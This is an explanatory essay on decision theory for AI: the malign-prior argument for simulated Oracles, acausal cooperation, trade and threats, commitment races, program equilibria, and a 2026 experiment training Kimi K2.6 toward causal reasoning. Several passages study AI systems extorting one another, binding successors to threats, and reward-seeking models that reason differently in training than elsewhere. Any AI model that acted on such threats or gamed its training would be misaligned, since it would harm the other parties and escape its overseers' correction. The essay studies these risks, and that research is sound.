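Simulators might also influence a system that has no goals, if it predicts its own future observations. Matolcsi gives an example in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*. Humanity asks a superintelligent Oracle whether humanity's president will, in ten years, approve of having gone to war with some aliens or of having given in to them. The humans would very probably win, and the aliens' demands are unjust, so war looks like the better choice.

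The Oracle, however, considers that simulating an Oracle at an important moment takes few resources, so most instances that see this question are probably in simulations. One plausible reason to run them is to sway real Oracles. If the Oracle concludes that most simulators share the aliens' values, it will expect them to show a simulated Oracle an unhappy president after war and a happy one after surrender. It therefore honestly reports that surrender is more likely to win approval. The simulators have then influenced a real war by running some simulations, or merely because the Oracle expected them to run some.

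Suppose the Oracle is 99% sure it is in such a simulation. In the real world, the president would approve of war with probability 0.9 and of surrender with probability 0.2. The Oracle's forecasts are then 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009 for war and 0.01 × 0.2 + 0.99 = 0.992 for surrender.

Matolcsi blames this mainly on the people asking for probabilities when they wanted good decisions. A decision about a real war affects many planets, while a decision in a small simulation affects almost nothing. If the real decision matters a million times as much, weighting the forecasts by importance returns them to about 0.9 for war and 0.2 for surrender. An agent that maximises expected utility over the whole world does this weighting automatically, whichever of the three theories it follows. The Oracle doesn't, because it values correct forecasts equally wherever it makes them.

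The Oracle also has different evidence from the people it advises. Matolcsi imagines a farmer who protests after the surrender that nobody would simulate his life in detail just to fool an Oracle. This argument gives the farmer good reason to think his world is real, but the Oracle replies that he may exist only as the one sentence it has heard him say.

The researcher Paul Christiano first made this argument in 2016, about an idealised predictor based on the Solomonoff prior. This predictor considers every program that could have produced its observations and gives more weight to shorter ones. Xu explains in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* that a short program that generates our observations might run a simpler universe whose inhabitants simulate ours. Those inhabitants would control part of the prediction, and could alter their simulation to change what we do.

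Opinions on the malign universal prior argument are divided. *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* says that the post's author has never been able to make sense of it. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* records its author's earlier objection that if an ideal reasoner takes simulators seriously, then so should we, and the reasoner's forecasts aren't the result of an attack. The author has since partly given up this view. Matolcsi's farmer example shows one way to answer this objection, since the Oracle and the people who consult it can reasonably disagree about whether they are simulated.

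The natural remedy is to weight forecasts by importance, but *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* presents this as unpromising, because the designers would have to define importance correctly before they had a system that could learn about the world. They could instead penalise explanations that take a lot of computation, which would count against a large universe surrounding a simulated Earth, but Matolcsi doesn't expect the best-known version of that penalty to be enough by itself. Matolcsi also thinks these problems probably won't matter in practice for some time, because more ordinary ones make a truthful Oracle hard to build and its forecasts dangerous to act on.

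## Cooperation, trade and threats between agents that never interact

Matolcsi's simulators hope to influence distant AIs by running copies of them. Other schemes need no simulations, only that one agent's choice is evidence about another's or that each can predict the other. Researchers call such dealings *acausal* because the agents have no causal contact. A causal agent has little reason to take part in them, but an evidential or updateless agent might give up a lot for beings it will never meet, and those beings might also be able to threaten it.

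### Helping strangers who think alike

Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* starts from a game devised by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people get the same letter and must answer C or D without consulting each other. A player who answers C gives each of the other 19 players $2, while a player who answers D gets $5. Each player wants money only for themselves. They get $38 each if all 20 answer C and $5 each if all answer D.

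A causal player answers D, which is worth $5 more whatever the others do. An evidential player considers how much more likely the others are to answer C if he does. If his answering C raises each one's chance of doing so by δ, he gains 19 × $2 × δ = $38δ in expectation, so he should answer C when δ is above 5/38, or about 13 percentage points. Hofstadter called cooperating on these grounds "superrationality".

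Correlations that strong are rare on Earth, and we usually have better evidence about what other people will do than our own choices provide. In Oesterheld's variant, a postal worker who has become almost perfect at predicting the answers tells the player that 18 of the other 19 will defect. The player's own choice now gives almost no further evidence about what they will do, so an evidential player defects. Everyone else who hears such a forecast defects too, even if the forecast is that all the others will cooperate. An updateless player still cooperates, because it would have committed to that before meeting the postal worker.

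Weak correlations can still matter in large groups. In an example from Arbital, a candidate called Kang loses an election by 50,220 votes to 50,833. A causal agent that supports Kang sees that one more vote would have changed nothing. But suppose 100,000 like-minded people were also deciding whether to vote. If one person's decision to vote is evidence that each of the others is 0.7 percentage points likelier to vote, it is evidence of about 700 extra votes for Kang, more than the 613-vote margin.

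Oesterheld applies this reasoning to the whole universe, which many physical theories imply is vast or infinite. It probably contains many agents who weigh the same question in much the same way. For example, an agent might care only about reducing suffering and have already removed most of it nearby. It can remove a little more, which is worth 1 to it, or build a flourishing society, which is worth 100 to agents elsewhere who care about art and knowledge. Far away, an art lover lives in a world that is full of art but also has a lot of suffering, which it could relieve with little effort. If the two reason alike, each one's decision to help is evidence that the other helps too. The idea is now usually called "evidential cooperation in large worlds".

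### When cooperation pays

Suppose there are N agents elsewhere with different values. If this agent cooperates, each of them is likelier to cooperate by δ. Each one that does so adds b to what this agent cares about, and cooperating costs this agent c. An evidential agent cooperates when

N · δ · b > c

With a million such agents, a shift δ of 0.0001 in each one's chance of cooperating, and a gain of 0.05 from each one that cooperates, the evidential gain is 1,000,000 × 0.0001 × 0.05 = 5. If an evidential agent gives up 1 to cooperate, it expects a net gain of 4. A causal agent sets δ to zero because nothing it does, including rewriting itself, can affect these strangers, so it expects a loss of 1 with no gain and declines.

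An updateless agent cooperates if cooperating is a good policy according to its prior. Whether a functional decision theory (FDT) agent cooperates is less clear, because nobody has a general test for which other minds count as running its decision procedure.

Agents that ignore this kind of cooperation may benefit without contributing, but they don't affect the calculation, because only the number of correlated agents enters the formula. Negative correlations are also unlikely to cancel the positive ones. Three agents can't all be each other's opposites, and Oesterheld shows that in a large group the average correlation can be strongly positive but only very slightly negative.

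Some people see this as a case of Pascal's mugging, where a tiny chance of an enormous reward determines a decision. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, a list of objections and replies on LessWrong, argues that whether it is one depends on how the strangers' choices are linked. In the example above, the agent expects 100 more strangers to cooperate if it does. If the links are largely independent, it can be confident that the number is near 100. It faces a 1 in 10,000 chance of a million more cooperators, and otherwise none, only if the strangers' choices all vary together.

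The same page describes a wager, proposed by the philosopher William MacAskill and colleagues, for an agent that is unsure which decision theory is right. If the agent weights each theory's verdict by its confidence in that theory, it should cooperate when 5 times its confidence in EDT is more than 1, that is, when its confidence is above 20%. With a billion correlated strangers instead of a million, 0.02% would be enough. The wager assumes that one can compare stakes across theories, and a committed causalist has no reason to accept it.

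The formula leaves out one cost. Other agents share this agent's values as well as its way of thinking, and when it gives something up for strangers, they probably do too. Suppose there are M of them, each likelier to cooperate by ε, and each one's sacrifice costs their shared values c. The condition becomes

N · δ · b > c · (1 + M · ε)

With 10,000 like-minded agents and a shift of 0.001 in each, the total loss is 11, and the gain of 5 no longer outweighs it.

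Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, builds this into a general model. An agent weights what it receives from other value systems by its belief that distant agents hold them, and weights its losses by its belief that distant agents share its own. In one example there are two value systems. Every agent divides its resources between them, and each system gets the square root of what an agent spends on it. Let p be an agent's probability that a distant agent holds the other values, and x the share that each agent gives to the other side. On average, a distant agent is then worth this much to it:

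(1 − p)√(1 − x) + p√x

This is highest when x = p² / (p² + (1 − p)²).

| Probability that a distant agent has the other values | Best share to give them | Gain over giving nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 50% | 41% |
| 1/4 | 10% | 5.4% |
| 1/10 | 1.2% | 0.6% |

The gain is roughly proportional to the square of the probability, because each side expects less and gives less when the probability is lower. Stuart Armstrong, who noticed the effect, calls it a "double decrease". The gain falls more slowly if returns diminish faster, as they do when value grows with the logarithm of what an agent spends.

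### Whose values, and how much weight

An agent that has decided to cooperate still has to work out what cooperating means. Oesterheld considers perfectly correlated agents who can each produce either a benefit u for their own values or a benefit v for each of k others chosen at random. If everyone helps others, each agent receives help k times on average, so helping is better whenever kv is greater than u. With k = 1, an agent should help a stranger whenever it can do even slightly more for the stranger's values than for its own. A comment under *Acausal normalcy* concludes that an agent's own values should guide its actions only to a very minor degree.

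An agent also cannot make an exception for itself. A player called Dennis might like everyone to adopt the rule "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis", but the others have no reason to favour Dennis. His reasoning is evidence only that a player called Dana is planning to exempt Dana.

Cooperation gets harder when the agents' situations differ. Oesterheld imagines three players who own pieces of cake and can send each other any amount, but can't talk.

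| Player | Value of a strawberry cake | Value of a vanilla cake | Starts with | One possible redistribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 strawberry, 1 vanilla (worth 3) | 1 strawberry, 2 vanilla (worth 5) |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 vanilla (worth 3) | 1 strawberry (worth 4) |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 strawberry (worth 1) | 2 vanilla (worth 2) |

This redistribution is better for everyone, but so are infinitely many others. Treutlein shows that all the players must maximise the same weighted sum of their utilities to reach an outcome where no player could do better without another doing worse. EDT doesn't supply the weights. Adding up the raw numbers doesn't solve the problem, because utility has no natural unit. Multiplying all of player 2's values by 100 would leave her preferences unchanged but make the total depend almost entirely on her utility.

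Treutlein suggests that agents might converge on the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of everyone's gains over what they would have without a deal. This is reasonable, but it remains a guess about how unfamiliar agents would behave. Treutlein also finds cases where this solution is unstable because some agents could do better by bargaining only among themselves.

### Are unlike minds correlated at all?

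Sceptics mostly accept the argument's logic but doubt its premises. In *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* (2023), Buhler says that the argument should change people's plans only if they have correlated counterparts with different values, can find out what those values are and how common each is, and know how to serve them. Buhler mainly doubts that people can find out what the values are.

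Correlation between decisions is fragile. Two agents that both accept evidential decision theory (EDT) won't necessarily make the same decision in the same circumstances. They also need similar evidence and similar ways of forming beliefs, and even one person may respond differently to the same argument depending on her mood or who presents it. Buhler compares how likely Alice after lunch is to be correlated with Alice before lunch and with a random alien who also believes in superrationality. The earlier Alice is obviously the likelier match, and she also shares the later Alice's values. Whatever makes two minds decide alike, such as a common origin or upbringing, will usually make them want similar things.

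*Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* (DiGiovanni, 2025) also concludes that agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values. DiGiovanni applies this to humans and early AIs, and probably to advanced superintelligences too. Buhler has since said that DiGiovanni makes the case better.

This objection is serious because it lowers δ and raises ε. A shift of 0.00001 in each of a million strangers is worth 0.5 in total, which is less than the 1 the agent itself gives up.

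Defenders have replied that the choice can be very abstract. An agent could commit to doing its best for the combined values of whichever agents it cooperates with, and many kinds of minds might be in a similar position when they consider that commitment. A commenter under *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* calls this "a huge crux" and remains unconvinced. Such similarity seems more plausible for AIs that have studied decision theory thoroughly than for people who have read one essay about it.

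Learning more can help or hurt an evidential agent. Finnveden argues that such agents will seek evidence about whether their correlations are strong enough to justify a deal, if that evidence is easy to get and could change the answer. But some other evidence predictably leaves an agent believing it is correlated with almost no one, much as a long log of its own choices does in the twin dilemma. An updateless agent avoids this problem because it judges the policy from its prior, though it then needs a prior over all the minds in the universe.

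An infinite universe causes a separate problem. If it contains infinitely many copies of an agent and each gains $1, the total gain is infinite, and it is no larger if each gains $2. Cooperating and defecting then seem equally good. Defenders of such cooperation answer that infinite totals are a problem for nearly every theory of what to do, and that several methods, such as giving some places less weight than others, rank the $2 outcome above the $1 outcome, as expected.

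### Offers to a partner one can only imagine

The LessWrong article *Acausal trade* describes two agents that each benefit by predicting what the other wants and doing it, although they can't communicate and may have no direct evidence that the other exists. The agents don't have to be similar. Each helps because it thinks the other can predict its choice and will help only in return.

In the article's example, one agent needs time and another needs space. If the first finds itself somewhere with plenty of space but little time, it can do little for itself but a lot for the second. The second may find itself somewhere with plenty of time but little space. On average, each would do better by being the sort of agent that serves the other's goal in such a place, provided that the other is too.

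The agent has to think it likely enough that a suitable partner exists and offers such terms. Call this probability e. The partner predicts the agent correctly with probability q, and its help is worth b to an agent that pays c for its own side of the bargain. If the agent pays, it gets b with probability eq, and if it doesn't, with probability e(1 − q). An evidential agent therefore trades when

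e · (2q − 1) · b > c

Suppose b is 10 and c is 1. If the agent is 50% sure of its partner, the partner's predictions must be right more than 60% of the time. If it is only 10% sure, even perfect predictions aren't enough. The same condition must hold for the partner, so an agent that is weak or predicts poorly has little to offer a powerful one.

An agent can't do better by planning to cheat at the last moment, because a good predictor will foresee that too.

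| What the agent has to do | CDT | EDT | UDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat similar agents' choices as varying with its own | No | Yes, until it learns what they chose | Yes |
| Treat a distant partner's forecast as varying with its choice | Only if it might be a simulation that the partner is running | Yes, until it learns the forecast | Yes |
| Keep its side of the bargain after learning what the partner did | No | No | Yes |

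An updateless agent is therefore the best suited to this kind of trade, but being updateless doesn't give it a partner. A commenter on *Who's afraid of acausal trades* argues that choosing policies exploits coordination that already exists, for example between one agent's instances at different times, but doesn't create it between strangers who have never thought about each other.

People disagree about how different trade is from evidential cooperation. Oesterheld treats superrationality as a special case of trade, in which the agents don't need to model each other because they are similar. One commenter on *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* doubts that similarity saves much work, since an agent still has to check that the correlation would hold after it decides to rely on it. Learning more about a partner usually helps with trade, but it can destroy the correlation that evidential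 cooperation depends on.

The hardest problem is that the agent doesn't know whom to trade with. An agent that imagines a civilization that would reward it for preserving forests can just as easily imagine one that would reward it for clearing them. If it thinks the two are equally likely and the rewards equally large, the incentives cancel out. *Acausal trade* recommends spreading favours over possible partners in proportion to their probability, but this helps only if the agent has reason to think some goals are more common than others. Evolution might supply such reasons for biological species, but the goals of distant AIs are much harder to predict.

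Efforts to spread one's values may also cancel out. Treutlein repeats Oesterheld's observation that an agent promoting its own values has evidence that others elsewhere are promoting theirs.

### Threats

An agent that can make conditional offers can also make conditional threats. Suppose a threatener demands $100, and carrying out the threat would cost it $25 and the victim $1,000. If the victim pays with probability p, the threatener expects to gain 100p − 25(1 − p) dollars, which is positive only when p is above 20%. A threatener that knows its target will refuse can only lose money, so it has no reason to make the threat unless it enjoys the harm or wants to frighten someone else.

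Causal and evidential agents that have received a credible threat both pay, because paying costs $100 and refusing costs $1,000. Either might refuse to protect its reputation, and either would commit itself to refusing if it had the chance early enough. An updateless agent compares policies. Since refusing costs ten times as much per threat, it refuses only if that policy reduces the number of threats it gets by more than 90%, and otherwise it pays.

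The theories also differ in how well an agent can threaten others. Once the victim has refused, carrying out the threat costs the agent $25 and gains it nothing. A causal or evidential agent therefore backs down unless it has a reputation to keep or has bound itself in advance, and a victim who knows this can ignore the threat. An updateless agent carries out the threat if threatening was the better policy judged by its prior, which makes its threats more believable.

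In an acausal threat, a distant AI harms something the agent cares about if it predicts that the agent won't serve its goals. A causal agent treats the prediction as fixed, sees no benefit in complying and refuses. A threatener that can predict this refusal has no reason to make the threat. The same reasoning prevents a causal agent from gaining anything through distant trade, but here it protects the agent, except against threateners that might be simulating it. An evidential agent is the most vulnerable because, if it believes that such a threatener exists, it treats its own compliance as evidence that the threatener predicted compliance and won't do the harm.

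| Agent with no reputation or prior commitment | Response to an ordinary credible threat | Response to a distant predictor's threat | After a victim refuses its own threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Pays | Refuses | Backs down |
| EDT | Pays | Complies if it thinks the threat likely enough | Backs down |
| UDT | Refuses if that deters enough threats | Refuses if that deters enough threats | Carries it out if the policy pays |

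### The race to commit

Two updateless agents may each have a policy of both making threats and ignoring them. Which one gives way depends on which treats the other's policy as fixed. *The Commitment Races problem* describes agents that care only about consequences as both "bullies" and "cowards", because they make threats, and give in to them, whenever doing so benefits them. Each therefore wants to bind itself before the other does. In the game of Chicken, where two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses, the first to throw out the steering wheel wins, but if both do so at once, they crash.

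The Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies how to prevent conflict between AI systems, gives an example in its 2026 research agenda. Two AIs want the same resource, and each can bind a successor to demand 60% of it. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may commit their successors to the demand before finding out.

Suppose that two uncommitted AIs would split the resource equally, that an AI facing a committed rival settles for 40% and leaves the rival 60%, and that two committed AIs fight and get nothing. Let r be the probability that the rival commits. An AI expects to get 60(1 − r) percent of the resource if it commits and 40r + 50(1 − r) = 50 − 10r percent if it waits, so committing is better when r is below 0.2. If neither AI treats its own choice as evidence about the other's, the symmetric equilibrium is for each to commit 20% of the time. They then fight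 in 4% of cases and get 48% each on average, instead of the 50% they would get if neither could commit. Two evidential AIs that knew they were very alike would both wait, because each would treat its own commitment as strong evidence that the other had committed too.

Well-meant commitments can also clash. *The Commitment Races problem* describes two AIs that each resolve to punish bullies but have slightly different ideas of a fair demand. The first uses the Nash bargaining solution, and the second uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. Suppose they are dividing 100 units, of which the first AI can use only 50. The Nash solution gives each of them 50, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first AI 33 and the second 67. If the first insists on 50 and the second on 67, their demands add up to 117, so each regards the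 other as a bully and they go to war.

Who moves "first" in such a race depends on what each agent has learned about the other when it commits, not necessarily on who commits earlier by the clock. An agent that works out in detail what its rival has decided may find it best to give in, so it has a reason to commit before thinking very hard. Becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, and a hasty agent makes them from a poor prior. People are partly protected because they are bad at binding themselves. In the post's example, a toddler threatened to hold her breath until she got candy, which could have gone very badly if she had been able to bind herself to the threat. An AI might be able to bind itself just by editing its code.

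Opinions differ on whether a very capable AI would easily solve the problem of commitment races. In April 2025, the post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* proposed that an agent avoid simulating its rival until it has committed itself. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw. The remaining, more modest claim is that the method might stop a small overlap in demands from turning into a disaster.

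The Center on Long-Term Risk favours changes to how agents bargain that leave every side better off, whatever their original strategies were. For example, agents could commit to accepting the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. They could also use surrogate goals. An AI could build a successor that minds some harmless event, such as someone printing a particular meaningless file, slightly more than it minds an attack on its servers. Someone who wanted to extort money from the successor would then threaten to print the file, and nothing of value would be lost if negotiations failed. The successor must make the same concessions as before, or the other side gains nothing by switching its threat. The other side may also worry that an agent with less to lose will start demanding more, and the group lists how to rule this out as an open question.

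### Agents that can read each other's code

Commitments are less dangerous when each side can see the other's before acting. Suppose two agents each submit a program to play a prisoner's dilemma for them, and each program can read the other's code. As before, each agent gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets nothing.

One option is a program that cooperates only if the other program is identical to itself. If the other agent has submitted it, submitting the same program earns 2 and anything else earns at most 1, so a causal agent submits it too. Game theorists call such a pair of programs a program equilibrium, since neither agent can do better by submitting a different one. The agent needs no acausal link, because its choice influences the other program, which reads its code and responds. Alice had no such influence when she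 and Bob chose programs that neither could see, so she defected.

Matching the text exactly is fragile. Two companies might write programs that behave the same way but differ by a comma, and these would defect against each other. A program called FairBot instead searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. It therefore cooperates with a program that always cooperates and defects against one that always defects.

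FairBot cooperates with a copy of itself, even though each program's choice depends on what it can prove about the other's. Let P be the statement that both programs cooperate. If there were a proof of P, each FairBot would find a proof that the other cooperates, so both would cooperate and P would be true. This reasoning can be carried out in ordinary arithmetic, so arithmetic proves "if P has a proof, then P". By Löb's theorem, a system that proves this about a statement also proves the statement itself. So there is a proof of P, and both programs find it and cooperate.

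The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley, ran a tournament of programs of this kind. transhumanist_atom_understander objects to the word "otherwise" in the programs' design, because a program can't search through infinitely many proofs and then defect. In practice it has to stop searching at some arbitrary point. These programs would also all cooperate if arithmetic turned out to be inconsistent, because an inconsistent system proves everything.

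The proposed alternative is a program that goes through all proofs in order, looking for "I should cooperate" and "I should defect" at the same time, and acts on whichever it finds first. The November 2026 attempt cooperated with itself, but it ran forever when it should have defected.

On 3 December, *Cooperation with simultaneous proof search* (transhumanist_atom_understander, 2026) described a version that does defect. The program cooperates if it first proves that there is a proof of the other's cooperation. It defects if it first proves that a proof of the other's defection comes earlier in the list than any proof of its own. It cooperates with itself and defects against a program that always defects. Like FairBot, it fails to exploit a program that always cooperates, so it gets 2 when it could have had 3. The two conditions came from a brute-force search, and their inventor admits having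 no rationale for them. When the software that checks such statements ran out of time on the match between two copies, Claude found the missing step, and Löb's theorem completed the proof.

These results require two programs whose code is short and precise enough to prove things about. A neural network with billions of weights doesn't meet this condition, even for someone who has all the weights, but an AI might delegate a negotiation to a simpler program that both sides can check.

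Reading each other's code also doesn't settle how agents divide the gains. An agent can submit a program that cooperates only with programs that accept 40% of the surplus, and a causal agent that reads it first will submit one that accepts. If both agents submit such a program before reading the other's, they get nothing. Agents that rely on correlation have the same problem. Treutlein proves that any outcome better for everyone than the ordinary equilibrium can be stable for them, given suitable beliefs about how their choices are correlated. FairBots avoid the problem only because the prisoner's dilemma has one obvious bargain, which is mutual cooperation.

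## What training produces and what tests of current models show

FairBot cooperates with its copy because its designers programmed in a rule that makes it do so, but developers don't write a decision rule into a language model. They train the model on text and then on rewards, and whatever decision theory it ends up following is a by-product. There are theoretical reasons to expect training on rewards to produce causal agents. Yet when researchers ask current models about Newcomb-like problems, the strongest ones mostly give answers that conflict with causal decision theory (CDT).

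### What trial and error settles on

In reinforcement learning, a program tries different acts and comes to prefer those that have earned it more reward. A value-based learner, one of the simplest kinds, keeps a running estimate of the reward each act earns. It usually takes the act with the highest estimate but occasionally tries another. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), Bell, Linsefors and colleagues worked out what such learners do when the reward depends both on the act they take and on their policy, which includes the probability of each act.

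Their example is a self-driving car. Suppose engineers have it drive carefully on some days and aggressively on others, choosing at random. Other drivers can't tell which kind of day it is and treat the car the same on both, so careful driving looks better because it leads to fewer accidents. But if thousands of these cars always drive carefully, other drivers learn that they can cut in front. Trips then take much longer, and some of the safety benefit disappears. The experiment measured the effect of driving carefully on a given day and missed the effect of being known to drive carefully.

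Newcomb's problem can work in the same way. Suppose the opaque box may hold 10 and the transparent box holds 5. The predictor knows that the learner takes one box with probability x, but can't foresee any particular choice, and it fills the opaque box with probability x. The average rewards are then:

One-boxing: 10x

Two-boxing: 10x + 5

A learner that one-boxes 80% of the time gets 8 on average when it takes one box and 13 when it takes both, so it starts taking both more often. As it one-boxes less, both averages fall, but taking both boxes still earns 5 more than taking one. The learner ends up always taking both boxes and earning 5, down from an average of 9 at the start. It would have earned 10 by always taking one box.

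Bell and colleagues prove that some learners can settle only on a ratifiable policy, one where every act the learner still takes is the best available given that policy. This holds for any learner whose estimates become accurate for whatever policy it settles on, and which becomes ever more likely to take the act with the highest estimate. Two-boxing is ratifiable but one-boxing is not. Although the learner has no concept of causation, it reaches the causal answer because it compares individual acts while its policy, and therefore the forecast, hardly changes.

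If the predictor can instead foresee each individual choice with 90% accuracy, the learner averages 9 from one-boxing and 6 from two-boxing, so the same algorithm learns to take one box. Bell and colleagues consider their version more realistic for AI, because a program can choose in a random-looking way even when its source code reveals the probabilities. But a company that runs the program on its own machines may also know the random numbers, which would let it predict individual choices, and training against such a predictor would favour one-boxing.

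The learner must also keep experimenting. If it stops trying the second box early on, it may never learn that taking both yields 5 more, and it can then keep one-boxing indefinitely.

In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. A learner that takes its top-rated act except for occasional experiments can't follow this policy, so it never settles. Learners that instead give each act a probability that rises with its estimated value can settle if they become more decisive slowly enough. Bell and colleagues simulated a variant in which escaping Death gives a reward of 10 and meeting Death in Aleppo still gives 5. With slow enough adjustment, the learner reliably came to choose Aleppo two-thirds of the time, which is also the best policy.

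In a game of rock-paper-scissors where a win scores 1, a loss scores −10, and the opponent plays each move with the same probability as the learner, both kinds of learner kept drifting from one favourite move to another. Bell and colleagues suspect that this never stops. They proved that learners of the second kind, which give better acts a higher probability, can fail to settle, but only in a more artificial problem.

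When an AI plays a symmetric game against copies of itself, the ratifiable policies are exactly the game's Nash equilibria, where neither player could gain by changing its policy alone. The only equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma is for both players to defect. A value-based learner that trains against its own current policy and meets the theorem's conditions will therefore defect if it settles on a policy.

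These proofs don't cover policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probability of each act directly. Developers commonly use these methods to train language models. The proofs also don't cover learners that record the value of whole policies instead of single acts. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work on such learners, which usually learn to do what evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends.

### Rewarding acts and rewarding outcomes

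The result of training also depends on how the reward is calculated. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, considers an agent that chooses whatever act it expects an overseer to score highest. The agent uses one decision theory to predict its score, and the overseer may use another to evaluate the act.

If an overseer waits to see how much money an agent gets in Newcomb's problem and uses that amount as the score, the overseer's views on decision theory make no difference. The agent faces the same problem with points instead of dollars. With the standard prizes and a predictor that is right 90% of the time, a causal agent therefore takes both boxes and an evidential agent takes one.

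Now suppose the overseer sees the agent's choice but never learns what was in the box. An overseer who uses EDT's formula will score one-boxing at 900,000 and two-boxing at 101,000. An overseer who uses CDT's formula will score two-boxing 1,000 higher than one-boxing, however likely they think the box is to be full. With either overseer, the agent's choice causes its score, so causal and evidential agents agree on how to get the highest score.

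| Basis of the score | Causal agent | Evidential agent |
|---|---|---|
| Money the overseer sees afterwards | Two-boxes | One-boxes |
| The act alone, valued with EDT's formula | One-boxes | One-boxes |
| The act alone, valued with CDT's formula | Two-boxes | Two-boxes |

Once the agent has taken both boxes, a causalist overseer agrees that it has probably won only $1,000 and that its expected winnings are $101,000. But if the overseer uses such estimates as scores, the agent will learn to one-box. To teach it to two-box, the overseer has to give scores that differ from their own estimates of its winnings.

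Oesterheld concludes that designers who want the overseer's theory to prevail should have the overseer give the score before seeing any results. This makes the scores less accurate and may slow learning. If the overseer sees both the act and its results, the designers need the two theories to match.

Sometimes the overseer can't see the results even by waiting. Oesterheld's example is an agent whose choices are correlated with those of agents in distant parts of the universe. Nobody can check whether the distant agents cooperated, so an AI that maximises its score will help them only if helping earns credit under its overseer's decision theory.

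Language models receive rewards both for acts, as when someone grades a model's essay on Newcomb's problem, and for results, as when a program checks whether the model's code works. Oesterheld's analysis assumes that the agent already has beliefs and a decision theory, so it doesn't settle which theory rewarding results would produce. Bell and colleagues partly answer this question for simple learners.

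### Models that want reward

In *Reward-seekers will probably behave according to causal decision theory* (2026), Alex Mallen predicts that more sophisticated systems that seek reward will probably follow causal decision theory. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one language model, briefly explains that many reinforcement learning algorithms select for actions that *cause* the policy to get high reward. These algorithms don't give the same advantage to actions that are only correlated with high reward.

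*Physics of RL* loosely defines a reward-seeker as a model that habitually reasons about wanting to achieve reward, and acts accordingly, across a range of training tasks. A rule about how to get reward would obviously be useful to such a model. But training need not produce a reward-seeker, since a model can learn to earn reward without having any concept of it. In the extreme case, the model memorises a table of what to do in each situation. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that the assumptions that make reward-seekers plausible also make several related goals plausible.

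Mallen's conclusion therefore depends on a model's goals as well as its training. A model with goals other than reward might reason causally during training because that earns reward, and differently elsewhere. It might also have picked up its views on decision theory from the text it was trained on before it received any rewards.

### Training Kimi against itself

*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* (2026) describes a direct test on the language model Kimi K2.6. The researchers wrote 32 prompts, each describing a prisoner's dilemma between Kimi and another instance with the same weights and prompt. In one, two captains decide how heavily to fish a lake. In another, Kimi has to write a haiku, and points depend on whether the haiku mentions a river. No prompt contained words such as "prisoner", "defect" or "decision theory", but Kimi reliably recognised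 the game.

The basic payoffs matched the twin dilemma for points. Each player got 1 if both cooperated and nothing if both defected, while a lone defector got 2 and the lone cooperator lost 1. In some prompts the lone defector got 10. At each of 70 training steps, the researchers sampled a group of 16 answers to each prompt. They scored each answer by the average points it would get against the other 15, then made it more or less likely according to how far its score was above or below the group's average.

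Under this procedure, a defector can never score below its group's average. Suppose k of the n answers in a group cooperate. With the basic payoffs, a defector's total against all the others is 2k, and a cooperator's total is (k − 1) − (n − k). The difference is

2k − (k − 1) + (n − k) = n + 1

With 16 answers, a defector scores 17 more points in total than a cooperator, or about 1.13 more per opponent, however many cooperate. For example, if 12 cooperate, each defector averages 1.6 and each cooperator about 0.47. The group's average is 0.75, so training makes the four defecting answers more likely and the twelve cooperating answers less likely.

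The same holds for any prisoner's dilemma. Write T for what a lone defector gets, R for what each gets if both cooperate, P for what each gets if both defect, and S for what a lone cooperator gets. A defector's lead is then

k(T − R) + (R − P) + (n − k)(P − S)

None of these terms can be negative, because T > R > P > S. If a player who defects against a cooperator gets 10 points, and 12 of the 16 answers cooperate, defectors lead by about 7.5 points per opponent. A larger temptation payoff therefore pushes the model harder towards defection.

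Answers average 1 point in a group where all cooperate and 0 in a group where all defect. Training doesn't use this difference because it compares answers only within a group. If all 16 answers make the same choice, they score the same and the model learns nothing from them. Training can therefore reduce Kimi's average score from 1 to 0 while rewarding the better-scoring answers at every step. The same thing happens to Bell and colleagues' learner in Newcomb's problem, although the Kimi experiment used a policy-gradient method that their theorem doesn't cover.

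If both copies used the same random numbers, they would always make the same choice, scoring 1 each when they cooperated and 0 each when they defected, so the training would favour cooperation. The experiment therefore doesn't show that all training against copies favours CDT.

The researchers published Kimi's reasoning on a prompt in which Kimi and a copy of it each run a market stall and can hold or cut their prices. At steps 1 and 35, Kimi went back and forth at length but held its price because it expected the copy to do the same. By step 70, it cut its price because that paid more whatever the other seller did. It still mentioned that the other seller was a copy, but took this to mean that both would reach the same conclusion and cut.

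### Did its views change too?

The researchers also asked Kimi in the abstract which decision theory is correct, taking 1,000 samples. After training, it was 3.4 times as likely to answer CDT as before. Before training, the answers that rejected CDT mostly favoured functional decision theory (FDT), updateless decision theory (UDT) or similar theories, rather than EDT itself.

They then gave Kimi 130 multiple-choice questions about its attitudes in varied Newcomb-like problems. Kimi switched from an answer that only EDT supports to one that only CDT supports on 24 questions, and switched the other way on 2. The net shift towards CDT was about 32% of the answers that had originally favoured EDT alone.

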